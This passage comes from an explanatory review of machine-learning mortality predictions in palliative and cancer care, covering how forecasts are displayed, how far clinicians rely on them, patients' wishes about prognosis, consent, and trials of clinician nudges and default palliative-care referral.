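| "40% risk of death within six months" | The clinician can compare it with the threshold for a particular action | It misleads if the model is poorly calibrated |
| "Life expectancy 18 to 24 months" | Doctors and families can plan around it | Many patients will live for a shorter or longer time |
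| "High risk" | It is quick to read | It hides the difference between a 15% risk and an 80% risk |
| "Poor prognosis compared with your other patients" | It helps a clinician decide whom to see first | It gives no idea of how long the patient may live |
| A list of names | It brings a patient to mind without putting a number in the clinician's head | The clinician can't tell a borderline case from an extreme one |

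A percentage is the most useful display for choosing between actions, because a conversation about goals is justified at a much lower risk of death than stopping chemotherapy is. But some scores, such as Epic's End of Life Care Index, look like percentages but are not.

The label "high risk" is easy to misread. A doctor who sees only the label may assume the patient will probably die soon, although most patients flagged in the Pennsylvania trial did not die during follow-up.

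*Recognising dying* suggests showing clinicians the question "Could they be dying?" when they open a patient's record, much like the prompts used for sepsis. It also argues that pursuing precise predictions may make clinicians less comfortable with uncertainty, which is a normal part of palliative care. A question leaves the judgement to the clinician, but it helps less than a prediction would if the clinician has no idea of the answer.

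### Giving reasons and asking for an estimate first

A display can list the variables that raised or lowered a patient's predicted risk, so that the clinician has a chance to spot a mistake, such as an old diagnosis that no longer applies. One neurosurgeon told Parsons and colleagues that if a model's output conflicted with the surgeon's own plan, it would be important to know why, particularly if the output favoured more aggressive surgery.

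But the listed reasons explain how the model calculated its prediction, and they may have little to do with why the patient is ill. For the Stanford patient with rectal cancer described earlier, the number of scans affected the prediction more than the cancer's spread to the liver. A doctor might reject a sound prediction because its main reason looks irrelevant, or accept a poor one because its reasons look sensible.

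Hospitals can also ask clinicians for their own estimate before showing them the model's. Clinicians then have to think about the patient independently, and the hospital can see any disagreement and collect data for comparing the two. Zachariah and colleagues could compare oncologists with a model because the oncologists had answered a three-month version of the surprise question in the software they used to order a new treatment. However, asking for an estimate adds work, and clinicians may stick to an answer once they have given it.

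### A randomized test with lung cancer cases

In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of displaying a mortality prediction on US oncologists who treat lung cancer. Seventy started the online survey in spring 2023 and 51 completed it. Those 51 had a median of seven years in practice, and 23 worked in community settings. Just over half were professional contacts of the lead researcher.

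Each oncologist read three vignettes, or short invented cases, about patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer. One patient was a 65-year-old waitress who was still working although the cancer had spread to her liver. Another was a 60-year-old man with several brain metastases who had lost 50 pounds in three months and spent most of the day in a chair. The third was a 60-year-old woman who exercised regularly, had never smoked and had a mutation that drugs can target. The researchers set the patients' life expectancies at 21, 4.5 and 35 months, respectively, using a published prognostic index that they had adjusted for newer treatments on the advice of five lung cancer specialists.

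For each case, the oncologists estimated life expectancy in months and said whether they would discuss advance care planning and whether they would refer the patient to palliative care. They then saw the same case with one added sentence from a hypothetical algorithm and answered the questions again. The sentence gave a range of months, a comparison with the doctor's other patients, or both. Every oncologist saw each version once, and the computer randomly matched versions to cases. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within 33% of the benchmark.

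| Display | Accurate estimates | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 54.9% | |
| Comparison with other patients | 56.8% | +2.0 |
| Range of months | 82.3% | +27.4 |
| Range and comparison | 88.2% | +33.4 |
| All three displays combined | 75.8% | +20.9 |

The comparison alone made almost no difference, which is unsurprising, since the doctors had to answer in months and the comparison included no figure in months. The study was too small to show whether adding the comparison to the range helped.

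The oncologists' recommendations hardly changed after they saw a prediction. They initially recommended advance care planning in 81.7% of cases and palliative care in 69.9%, then changed 1.3% of their recommendations on planning and 0.7% of those on palliative care.

Recommendations for the sickest patient could hardly increase, because 98.0% of the oncologists already recommended planning and 94.1% recommended palliative care. They could increase more for the patient with the best prognosis, for whom the figures were 64.7% and 43.1%. Guidelines recommend both for all three patients, but learning that this patient would probably live for 30 to 40 months gave the oncologists no new reason to refer her. Parikh and colleagues also suspect that the oncologists anchored on the decisions they had made moments earlier.

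The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the algorithm's range was centred on the benchmark that the researchers used for scoring. For the waitress, any estimate from 14 to 28 months counted as accurate, so a doctor could give an accurate answer by repeating the algorithm's "18 to 24 months". The study shows that many oncologists will adjust their estimates towards an algorithm's prediction, but it can't show whether they would recognise a bad prediction, because none of the predictions was wrong.

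### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Clinicians over-rely on a model when they follow a wrong prediction or give a prediction more weight than its accuracy justifies, which could lead a surgeon to withhold a useful operation. They under-rely on it when they dismiss a correct warning, which could leave a dying patient without a conversation about hospice.

The studies of wrong predictions that Parikh and colleagues cite come from medical imaging. In one, 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays performed worse after seeing inaccurate AI predictions, and experience did not explain which of them benefited from AI. In another, explanations made at most a modest difference when the model was systematically wrong. Radiologists also sometimes trust their own impression over an accurate AI result. But they can look at the image again, while an oncologist has nothing comparable to check a six-month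 forecast against.

*An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) measured how far clinicians shift their own estimates towards a prediction they are shown. The 283 participants worked in palliative care, nearly all in the UK. Each read five summaries based on real patients with advanced cancer and estimated each patient's chance of surviving for two weeks. They then saw a second estimate and gave a final answer. All the second estimates came from the same algorithm, but half of the participants believed they came from a clinician in another profession.

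The researchers calculated the weight that participants gave to this advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a clinician gives to advice is how far they move from their first estimate toward it, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. A clinician who starts at 60%, sees advice of 90% and ends at 75% has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. The average weight was 0.44 when participants thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.31 when they thought it came from a colleague. Doctors gave advice less weight than nurses did, but both groups gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm.

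This is not clear evidence of over-reliance. The researchers had told the algorithm group that the algorithm was about as accurate as a doctor or nurse. Averaging two equally accurate estimates usually works best, which means a weight of 0.5. By that standard, participants gave the algorithm about the right weight on average and gave their colleagues too little. But the weights varied widely, so some answers barely moved and others moved most of the way to the advice. The study also can't show whether clinicians would have resisted wrong advice, because the researchers did not plant any.

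In both of these trials everyone gave their own estimate first, so neither can show whether doing so protects against over-reliance.

Of the neurosurgeons Parsons and colleagues interviewed, five worried that surgeons would rely too much on a model's prognosis, while two thought surgeons would pay it little attention because they already trusted their experience and guidelines. One described operating on a young man with a tumour deep in the brain and very unfavourable test results, who then lived for more than two years. The surgeon thought an algorithm would have predicted three to eight months and ruled out surgery, and that prediction would have helped cause an early death. This is a real danger, but surgeons may remember an exceptional survivor better than the patients who died as expected.

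Vignettes leave out much of what makes these decisions hard. The oncologists had no patient in front of them, no family asking questions and no queue in the waiting room. They also had to read the prediction, which a busy doctor could skip. They recommended planning and palliative care more often than doctors do in practice, possibly because they knew researchers would see their answers.

A vignette study could also underestimate a model's effect. Many doctors already agree that they should talk to a patient about dying but keep putting it off. A reminder on the day of the visit might help them start the conversation even if it doesn't change their estimate of how long the patient will live, but only trials in live clinics can test that.

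### Where clinicians disagree

For *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, Postill, Dent and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Canadian family medicine residents, four of them twice. The researchers asked about a hypothetical tool that could accurately predict how many weeks a patient had left. One resident thought such a "deadline" would help the doctor, patient and family accept the coming death and prepare for it. Another thought that knowing the deadline would spoil the time that remained.

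The residents also disagreed about when the tool would be useful. Many saw a role for it only in the last weeks of life, but one would use a six-month forecast to start talking about palliative care and the patient's wishes. Another said that even knowing the date of death would not change the care they gave. Some would have preferred predictions of pain, breathlessness or response to treatment. Because the researchers had asked about an accurate tool, the interviews show less about how the residents would handle one that is often wrong.

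Postill and colleagues recommend that such models run only when a clinician asks for a prediction. That would spare patients a forecast nobody wanted, but it would also prevent the model from giving an early warning when a doctor has not considered that a patient might die soon. A hospital could instead run the model for everyone, show the doctor only a flag, and provide the numerical prediction on request.

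Ahmad, Mason and colleagues (2025) spoke to three doctors, two occupational therapists and a nurse at one English hospice for *Exploring Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on AI in Palliative Care*. One wanted software to search the records every day for patients with bad symptoms or heavy use of as-needed medicines, but worried that a model developed on one group of people might not suit others. Another found it hard to picture AI in a job that was mostly human contact.

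The six people interviewed all came from one hospice, so they can't represent a profession. None had any training in AI, and the interviews took place in spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Hospice staff also need an early warning less than most clinicians do, since by the time they meet a patient, someone has usually recognised that the patient is dying.

The cancer clinicians in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' study mostly favoured a six-month prediction, but they were thinking of different patients. A social worker said that many Chinese immigrant patients wanted a definite number so they could prepare a proper funeral and speak to relatives. One oncologist thought that patients often recognised their decline gradually and peacefully, and did not want a prediction to disturb that.

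### Whether patients want a number

In *Study of Patient and Physician Attitudes Toward Automated Prognostic Models for Patients*, Hildebrand, Chang and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people with metastatic cancer, five relatives and ten oncologists a survival report from a machine-learning model. The report, for another patient, included a predicted survival curve and the variables behind it. Every patient and doctor who completed the interview wanted the option of using the model. Patients generally said they would trust its results completely if their doctor presented them, which puts a lot of responsibility on the doctor. Some patients reacted badly to seeing a median survival time, even though it was someone else's.

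A patient can want the option of seeing a prediction without wanting the number itself. In *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction*, one glioblastoma patient was open to the model but more interested in quality of life than in life expectancy. Another feared that doctors would soften the truth because she was upset, and she liked the idea of a source without emotions.

Many of the women with metastatic breast cancer in *An Information Tool Incorporating Real-World Outcome Data for Women* were reluctant to see figures about their prognosis. Some thought statistics would not apply to them or would influence their lives too much, and one said, "I do not want to think I only have a year left". Not knowing helped some of them keep up hope. Others wanted the figures available only on request, or when the disease progressed and they had a decision to make.

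Patients may want more information than clinicians expect. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis* reports a survey in an Islamic cultural context in which 84.2% of patients thought doctors should tell people they have cancer. Only 36.3% thought doctors should disclose a poor prognosis, compared with 6.7% of healthcare providers. A doctor there who relied on colleagues' views would withhold the prognosis from many patients who wanted it, but telling every patient would upset many who did not want to know.

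### When a probability sounds like a verdict

In interviews by Parsons and colleagues, five of the 13 patients and seven of the 14 caregivers raised loss of hope as a concern, compared with one of the 15 neurosurgeons. One caregiver imagined a patient who had hoped to live two years but stopped fighting after hearing that the model predicted one, although the model was wrong. One patient feared that people would take a prediction as "gospel truth", but also found hope in knowing that some people beat the odds.

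Patients can take even a vague label to mean they are dying when nobody explains it. In *When Ubiquitous Health Data Stops Helping*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people with terminal illnesses and eight doctors in China about bedside monitors, health apps and wearable devices. None of these displays was designed to predict death, but one man read a falling blood glucose curve as a sign of how much time he had left. A woman's app kept reporting something "abnormal", and at first she thought each time that she might be about to die. She could call a doctor but was afraid of annoying them over nothing. The word "flagged" in a patient portal might well alarm patients in the same way.

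Clinicians can reduce the risk by describing what happened to a group of similar patients instead of predicting what will happen to one. Using the Pennsylvania trial's figures, a doctor could say that of 100 similarly flagged patients, about 35 died during follow-up and 65 were still alive, and that nobody can tell which group this patient will be in. Clinicians also need to explain a median survival time, because half of similar patients live longer than that.

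Charts may also help. *Head and neck cancer patients' preferences for individualized prognostic information* found that all 15 patients in four of the focus groups preferred a spoken explanation with a chart to words alone, and the pie chart was the most popular. They also wanted doctors to find out first whether a patient was ready to hear a prognosis.

A patient who asks a chatbot for a prognosis may get an answer without any such preparation, and the chatbot may have little information about them. One man in the Chinese interviews used an AI assistant on his phone for health advice and had to tell it in every conversation that he could no longer exercise. He was not asking for a prognosis, but one made without such a basic fact would be of little use. The programme of the National Academies' *AI and Human Connection in Serious Illness Care* (2026), a webinar series scheduled for October,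 includes the question of what health systems owe patients when they offer them AI tools directly.

### Consent to being scored

A model that screens a whole clinic calculates a risk of death for people who never asked for one. Asking them for permission would raise the subject of death with thousands of patients, most of whom are in no immediate danger. But the patients in the study by Hildebrand and colleagues wanted to know if a model was being used in their care. A caregiver told Parsons and colleagues that if doctors used a model without saying so and it turned out to be wrong, "I don't trust the physicians anymore".

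Patients may also care about how else the prediction is used. One glioblastoma patient did not object to the model but worried that companies might one day use the data to set health insurance prices. Rhee, Miller and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people for *A qualitative study with patients, care-partners, clinicians, and bioethicists* and recommended restricting the data to clinical care, explaining the tools to patients and setting up oversight committees. An insurer that runs its own mortality model would need a particularly strict separation between the staff who offer palliative care and those who set prices or approve treatment.

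Hospitals can tell patients about the model briefly. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, disclosing that AI had helped to write a message did not greatly reduce satisfaction, and people preferred the shortest disclosure. A forecast of death is more serious than a routine message, so patients may want to know more. A hospital could tell all patients that it uses software to find people who might need extra support, and let them opt out. Clinicians could then mention the model whenever its prediction had prompted a conversation.

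### Telling patients or letting them choose

The strongest reason to disclose a prognosis is that patients make irreversible decisions without it. One caregiver told Parsons and colleagues that the family had agreed to brain surgery because they believed it would give the patient another year. The caregiver said that the surgery made little difference and that they would not have put him through it if they had seen a prediction from the model. The caregiver was speaking in hindsight and assuming that the model would have been right. But a patient who overestimates the benefit of treatment can't make an informed choice between treatment and hospice.

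Frank discussion may also do less harm than doctors fear. *Giving information strategically and transparently*, by Prigerson, Russell and Kakarala, reports a pilot trial of a method that helps oncologists explain a prognosis clearly. The method did not appear to damage patients' relationships with their oncologists or increase anxiety or depression, although the researchers want a larger trial to confirm this. Because the method involves a conversation with an oncologist, the result does not support just sending patients a number.

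Patients should arguably decide whether to hear a prediction because nobody can take it back. Someone who would rather live without a number in mind loses that choice on hearing it, and the number may be wrong for them. Patients can also say what matters to them without knowing their predicted risk. A person who never wants to go back into intensive care can say so whether the risk is 20% or 60%.

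Clinicians can resolve most of the conflict over disclosure by first asking patients what they want to know. *Preferences for Communication About Prognosis Among Children With Cancer, Parents, and Oncologists* found that most patients and parents thought doctors should find out what people want to hear before disclosing a prognosis. A minority objected, some because they trusted doctors to decide what was necessary and others because they thought doctors had a duty to disclose the prognosis regardless. Patients can change their minds, so clinicians should not treat one refusal as final.

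When a patient does not want to hear a prognosis, a doctor can often respect that and still give the patient enough information to decide, for example by saying that an operation is unlikely to help and that time may be short. This is harder with hospice, because a doctor who says that a patient qualifies under Medicare reveals a prognosis of six months or less to anyone who knows the eligibility rule.

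## Using a flag to prompt a conversation about care goals

A flag helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it. In most trials so far, mainly in cancer clinics, the flag was meant to prompt a serious illness conversation, a structured talk about prognosis, priorities and wishes for care. Reminders to clinicians made these conversations much more common. The evidence that the reminders changed patients' care is weaker, and few researchers have asked patients whether they benefited.

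### What the conversation contains

Many US clinicians follow the Serious Illness Conversation Guide, a script from the research centre Ariadne Labs. The clinician first asks what the patient understands about the illness and how much they want to know, then shares the prognosis accordingly. Other questions cover the patient's goals and fears, the abilities they can't imagine living without, how much treatment they would accept for a chance of more time, and how much their family knows. The clinician then recommends next steps and records the answers in the medical record, where doctors new to the patient can find them.

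*Navigating and Communicating about Serious Illness and End of Life* (Jackson, 2024) groups conversations about care goals with advance care planning and palliative care, because all three aim to match treatment to the patient's goals and values. For example, if a patient would go through almost anything to live a few more months, the clinician can plan for that.

The conversations may not achieve this aim. An earlier randomized trial tested a programme that trained cancer clinicians to use the guide, without an algorithm. Advisory Board (2019) quotes an editorial by Belinda Kiely and Martin Stockler, who found "no demonstrable effects" on the trial's two main outcomes: whether care matched patients' goals and whether patients felt at peace. They still thought the results should reassure clinicians that such conversations are unlikely to make patients more anxious or depressed. *Effect of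 Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) describes the programme more favourably, as having eased anxiety and depression. A reminder system could therefore produce many more conversations without bringing care closer to what patients want.

### How the flag reached the clinician

At the University of Pennsylvania, the algorithm ran every Thursday morning on all patients with an appointment in the following week. Each clinician then received an email with the number of serious illness conversations they had held in the past four weeks and a message comparing them with their colleagues. The message differed for clinicians with fewer than eight conversations, those with more, and the ten who had held the most.

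The email linked to a list of the clinician's highest-risk patients for the coming week, all with a predicted risk of at least 10%. The list described them as patients "who may benefit from an SIC" (a serious illness conversation) and showed who had held any earlier conversation, and when. On the morning of the appointment, a text message reminded the clinician to consider having the conversation. The text went out by default, but the clinician could stop it by ticking a box on the list, and the system skipped patients who had had a conversation in the previous two months.

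All three components are nudges, meaning prompts or defaults that steer a choice without removing any option. But the comparison clinics also had some of this support. All the clinicians had trained with the guide at least three months earlier, and for about a year they had received weekly emails with bar charts showing how many conversations they had held compared with their colleagues. Those emails stopped when a clinic switched to the new system. The trial therefore tested a patient list, a text message and a redesigned email against an older email.

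### A trial with a staggered start

The trial began in June 2019 with 78 clinicians at nine cancer clinics, which the researchers combined into eight groups. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every group eventually receives the intervention, starting at randomly assigned times.

| Weeks | Groups with the new reminders | Groups still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0 | 8 |
| 5–8 | 2 | 6 |
| 9–12 | 4 | 4 |
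| 13–16 | 6 | 2 |
| 17–40 | 8 | 0 |

The staggered start helps separate the effect of the reminders from other changes over time. If a hospital campaign had made these conversations more common everywhere that autumn, the increase would have looked like an effect of the reminders in a simple before-and-after study. In this trial, the increase would also have appeared in clinics that were still waiting to start the reminders.

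This protection ended after week 16, when no clinics were still waiting for the reminders. From then on, the analysis could not fully separate the effect of the reminders from the effects of other changes. Follow-up continued until 20 April 2020, several weeks into the COVID-19 pandemic.

The design also makes the raw percentages harder to compare, because clinics that switched late contributed more of the control visits. In the first 16 weeks, myeloma patients made up 21% of control visits and 5% of visits with the reminders, while patients with gastrointestinal cancers made up 5% and 20%. The researchers therefore adjusted their results for clinic group and time period.

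### The effect on conversations

After 16 weeks, Manz and colleagues found that clinicians had documented a conversation at 15.2% of visits by flagged patients, compared with 3.6% in the control period. The algorithm had also flagged patients in the control period, but without notifying clinicians, so both figures refer to patients above the same threshold. In the 40-week results, published in 2023, the rate rose from 3.4% to 13.5%, so most of the increase had lasted for months.

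The reminders had a clear effect, but "four times as many conversations" probably overstates it. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, and a value of 1 means no difference. The raw 40-week figures give an odds ratio of about 4.5, but the adjusted figure was 2.62, with a 95% uncertainty range of 1.84 to 3.72. The adjusted ratio would raise the starting rate of 3.4% to about 8%, instead of 13.5%. The rest of the raw increase may reflect the mix of clinics or a change over time.

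Even with the reminders, clinicians documented no conversation at more than 86% of flagged visits. That figure understates how many patients had a conversation, because a patient with several visits may need only one. Among patients who died, 31.4% had a documented conversation in the intervention period, compared with 19.5% in the control period. More than two thirds of those who died still had no conversation documented during the trial.

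The reminders seem to have helped some patients who were otherwise less likely to have a conversation. Among people covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, the conversation rate across all visits rose from 0.9% to 5.2%, a larger relative increase than among other patients.

### Cancer treatment in the last two weeks

Guidelines treat chemotherapy in the last days of life as a sign of low-value care. Manz and colleagues had end-of-life treatment records for 1,188 patients who died after at least three oncology visits in their last year. Of those whose last visit came before their clinic switched to the reminders, 10.4% (24 of 231) received chemotherapy or a checkpoint inhibitor, a type of immunotherapy, in their last 14 days. Of those whose last visit came afterwards, 7.5% (72 of 957) did, a difference of about one patient in 35.

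These counts give an odds ratio of 0.70, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.43 to 1.14, so the raw difference could be due to chance. But the paper's adjusted odds ratio is 0.25, with a range of 0.11 to 0.57. An odds ratio of 0.25 would cut a rate of 10.4% to about 3%, well below the observed 7.5%. For both 0.25 and 7.5% to be right, about a quarter of the later patients would have received late treatment if there had been no reminders.

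An adjustment can legitimately reveal an effect that raw figures hide. If oncologists at the clinics that switched early tended to give treatment closer to death, the control group would contain too few of their patients, and the raw comparison would understate the benefit. But this adjustment was based on little data. Each clinic spent 4 to 16 weeks as a control and at least 24 weeks with the reminders, so the control group of patients who died was small. Only 24 of them had received late treatment, an average of three per clinic group, so a few patients could have changed the estimate considerably.

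The results for flagged and unflagged patients add to the doubt. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.37 for patients the algorithm flagged and 0.84 for the others, and neither result was statistically significant. The ratio for all patients was 0.25, which is lower than both, when it would normally fall between them.

The raw fall was also small among flagged patients, from 8.3% to 7.2%. Most of the overall fall came from unflagged patients, for whom the paper reports a drop from 12.9% to 6.3%. Those percentages are based on group totals of 70 and 347 patients, but the paper uses totals of 50 and 261 for the same groups when it reports hospital deaths and intensive care. With the smaller totals, the fall would be from 18% to about 8%. Either way, only nine unflagged control patients had received late treatment.

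The reminders may well have reduced late treatment, but the adjusted odds ratio is too unstable to use for estimating by how much. The raw difference of about three percentage points is a safer estimate, although the true effect could be zero.

### Hospice use and spending

Hospice use barely changed. Among 856 patients eligible for a hospice affiliated with the health system, 59.6% enrolled in the control group and 60.6% in the intervention group. The average stay was 23.9 days in the control group and 25.5 in the intervention group. Rates of death in hospital and of intensive care in the last month showed no clear change. However, the adjusted odds ratio for hospice enrolment was 1.42 (range 0.78 to 2.59), so the trial was too small to rule out a useful increase.

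*Spending Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Communication Nudges in Oncology* (2024) compared costs for 1,187 patients from the trial who had died by December 2020. In the last six months of life, average spending was $378 a day with the reminders and $450 without them. After adjustment the difference was $75 a day, or about $13,700 per patient. Most of the savings came from cancer drugs. Spending on hospice, long-term care and acute hospital care did not differ.

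Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, told Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, that the savings were larger than he had expected from the fall in late chemotherapy. He said that other events during the study, such as COVID, might have contributed. Savings also appeared whether or not a patient had a documented conversation. Clinicians may have talked to patients without filing the form, the reminders may have changed their treatment decisions without a conversation, or the savings may have had another cause. Lower spending is an improvement only if patients wanted less treatment, and the trial did not measure whether they did.

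The trial collected no reports from patients about their mood, quality of life or whether they felt their doctor had understood them. Manz and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for future trials to prioritize such measures.

### Whether more notes mean better conversations

This trial counted a visit as including a conversation if the clinician filed a note with the serious illness template within 28 days and before the patient's next visit. *Time of Clinic Appointment and Serious Illness Communication in Oncology*, a later analysis of the same trial, explains that the notes were used as a proxy because nobody made audio recordings of the conversations. A clinician who received a weekly email about their number of notes could have raised that number by writing up talks they were already having, or by filling in the template after a hurried exchange.

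In *Impact of behavioral nudges on the quality of serious illness conversations*, Li, Ferrell and colleagues examined whether the reminders had lowered the quality of the conversations. They scored a sample of the notes by how many recommended topics each covered. Notes written with the reminders were about as thorough as those written without them.

This makes it less likely that clinicians were simply ticking boxes. But the number of topics a note covers is an unreliable guide to how well the conversation went, and the note doesn't show whether the patient later received the care they had asked for. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist published in September 2026 for AI tools in palliative care, argues that developers should judge these tools by outcomes such as symptoms, quality of life and whether care matches patients' goals. It describes the evidence so far as thin.

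### Adding more nudges

After the first trial, the Pennsylvania cancer centre made the flags and text messages routine. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether further nudges would add anything. The trial enrolled 4,450 patients with a predicted six-month mortality risk of at least 10%, cared for by 163 clinicians at four hospitals and six community practices. All the clinicians received the text reminders, even for patients in the control group.

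The researchers randomly assigned teams of clinicians to receive either weekly comparisons with their peers or no comparisons. Separately, they assigned patients to receive either a three-question survey before their visit, meant to prepare them for the conversation, or no survey. This produced four groups.

| Nudges | Patients | Conversation within six months | Palliative care referral | Aggressive care among those who died |
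|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text reminders only (control) | 1,004 | 11.2% | 8.4% | 46.9% |
| Plus peer comparison | 1,179 | 11.5% | 8.0% | 41.9% |
| Plus patient survey | 997 | 11.5% | 8.1% | 39.5% |
| Plus both | 1,270 | 14.1% | 7.6% | 42.7% |

Used together, the two additions raised the rate of documented conversations by 2.9 percentage points, or about one extra conversation for every 34 patients, but neither made a difference on its own.

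The paper's headline figure of 1.55 comes from an analysis of how quickly conversations took place. It measures how much more the two nudges achieved together than their separate effects would predict. The combined group's result relative to the control group is about 1.46, which is 1.55 multiplied by the separate effects of the peer comparison (0.95) and the survey (0.99). The uncertainty range for 1.55 ran from 1.00 to 2.40, so the evidence that the nudges reinforced each other was borderline.

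Palliative care referrals did not increase. Aggressive care meant chemotherapy in the last 14 days of life, a hospital stay in the last 30, or hospice admission in the last three. It was slightly less common in all three groups with added nudges, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The paper gives an odds ratio of 1.47 for the combined group, which looks like an increase in aggressive care even though the raw rate was lower than in the control group. This figure also appears to measure the extra effect of combining the nudges, since multiplying it by the two separate odds ratios gives about 0.85, which matches the raw percentages.

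Patients in the later trial were less ill than those in the first. Their median predicted risk was 18% to 19%, compared with about 35% for flagged visits in the first 16 weeks of the earlier trial. This may help explain why the control group's rate of documented conversations was 11.2% over six months, while clinicians in the first trial documented conversations at 13.5% of flagged visits. Takvorian and colleagues suggest that nudges may have reached the limit of their effect, since more than 80% of patients in every group still had no documented conversation. They think larger gains may require more intensive help, such as trained lay health workers.

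About half of the patients sent the survey answered it. Of those who answered, 88% wanted to know "all the details" from their care team, and 62% were willing to go through "everything" for the possibility of a longer life. If clinicians follow wishes like these, more conversations will not necessarily lead to less treatment or earlier hospice care.

Results published in 2026 suggest that reminding clinicians can lead to more conversations about care goals without a mortality model. The ASCO Post's *Two-Pronged Nudges Result in Timely Conversations Around Priorities of Cancer Care* describes a trial of 1,051 patients at an academic cancer centre. Patients entered the trial when they started a treatment usually given to people with a poor prognosis. Within 60 days, 10.7% of the control group had a documented conversation, compared with 16.7% of patients whose clinician received an email reminder,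 10.6% of those who received a letter and questionnaire, and 17.3% of a group that combined the two approaches. Only the combined group differed significantly from the control group, but the clinician's email seems to have produced nearly all of the increase.

The researchers also used software to search for conversations in the free text of clinicians' notes. This search found higher rates, 22.6% in the control group and 32.5% in the combined group, so the official form had missed about half of the conversations. The gap between the two groups was also wider than on the forms, so the reminders did more than persuade clinicians to use the form for conversations they were already having.

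### Making referral the default

With a text message, a busy oncologist still has to start the conversation. *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that passed the task to someone else. The researchers randomly assigned 15 community clinics in Tennessee to default referral or usual care. The trial included 562 patients with advanced lung cancer or gastrointestinal cancers other than colorectal cancer.

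Every Sunday, software searched the records of patients with appointments in the coming week and gave each a score for palliative care need. The score was a sum of points for risk factors drawn from national guidelines, not a machine-learning prediction of mortality. Staff then checked the patient's chart. At clinics with default referral, the oncologist received a message explaining why the patient qualified. The oncologist had 48 hours to opt out and was asked to give a reason for doing so. Otherwise, a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment with a palliative care specialist.

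Clinicians opted out for only 10.5% of patients, most often because they thought the symptoms were not severe enough. Of the remaining patients, 63% accepted the offer.

| Outcome | Usual care | Default referral |
|---|---|---|
| Palliative care visit within 12 weeks | 8.3% | 43.9% |
| Cancer drugs in the last 14 days of life | 16.1% (14 of 87) | 6.5% (6 of 92) |
| Hospice entry less than 3 days before death | 13.8% | 9.8% |
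| Died within 24 weeks | 32.7% | 31.1% |
| Change in quality of life at 24 weeks (scale of 0 to 56) | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Change in feeling heard and understood (scale of 0 to 4) | 0 | −0.1 |

The effect on palliative care visits was large and clear. The fall in late treatment is promising, but it is based on 20 patients in total, and the difference in raw counts is borderline statistically significant. The paper gives an odds ratio of 0.3 with an uncertainty range of 0.1 to 0.7, which would normally imply stronger evidence than its reported P value of 0.05. The quality-of-life results have a similar mismatch, so the stated uncertainty ranges warrant some caution.

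Default referral did not clearly reduce late hospice entry, and it did not improve survival, quality of life or patients' sense that clinicians had heard and understood them. The results for quality of life and feeling heard are weak evidence either way, because only 78 people completed the surveys at 24 weeks, about half of those who had started them. The researchers also compared patients who had received palliative care with a random subset of the control group, which loses some of the protection against bias that randomization provides.

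Parikh and colleagues suggest that patients may have had too few appointments to benefit. Those who saw a specialist had about three visits, while patients in some earlier trials that improved quality of life had up to six. The researchers also suggest that nudges might affect chemotherapy more than hospice use because an oncologist decides whether to order another cycle, while the timing of hospice referral also depends on factors such as local hospice services.

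### Trials outside cancer

Hospital patients are often sicker than people at a cancer clinic, and doctors have only a few days to act. *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied a machine-learning model at a community hospital in St Louis. On each patient's second day, the model estimated the risk of death within 30 days or discharge to hospice. Research staff checked the charts of patients who scored above 0.25, chose up to four a day and messaged their doctors to encourage a conversation about care goals.

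Doctors documented a discussion of care goals with 60% of these 168 patients, compared with 16% of similar patients at three nearby hospitals without the messages. Before the study, the rates had been 16% and 11%. The researchers did not randomize patients or hospitals, but other differences between the hospitals are unlikely to explain such a large change. Too few patients entered hospice to show whether the messages affected hospice use.

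Only 7% of the patients whose doctors received a message died within 30 days of admission, although their average score was 0.44. The score also covered discharge to hospice, and the researchers had excluded patients who already had a documented care plan or limits on treatment, who were probably the most likely to die. Most of the remaining patients had at least another month to live, so it may have been a good time to discuss care goals, but a doctor who read a score of 0.44 as a 44% chance of death would have been far too pessimistic.

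*Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023) tested a tool that predicted patients' need for palliative care rather than their risk of death. The randomized trial had a staggered start across 12 nursing units at two hospitals. Palliative care consultations increased and hospitalizations fell, according to a summary of the trial from the Center to Advance Palliative Care. Much of the trial took place during the pandemic, but the staggered start makes it easier to separate the tool's effect from changes that affected all units at once. In 2026, Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic, Bayesian Health Develop Solution to Expand Palliative Care Access* reported that the Mayo Clinic and a software company had developed another tool for identifying hospital patients who might benefit from palliative care.

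Other digital tools have produced mixed results. *Automated EHR Alerts Strengthen Palliative Care Access* reports a pooled analysis in which automated alerts from medical records tended to increase palliative care consultations, although the effects varied widely between studies. *A novel referral system to optimize timing to specialized palliative care* (October 2026) compared 190 people with advanced cancer seen before a hospital introduced a digital referral tool with 190 seen afterwards. The tool combined patients' reported symptoms with signs of prognosis, and oncologists had to complete it at every visit. Doctors referred 20% of the first group and 21% of the second within 24 weeks, though referrals came earlier in the second group for people with breast or prostate cancer.

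### Flags from insurance claims

Most of these systems used a hospital's or clinic's own medical records. Insurers already run mortality models on claims data, but trials provide little evidence on whether the resulting flags change care.

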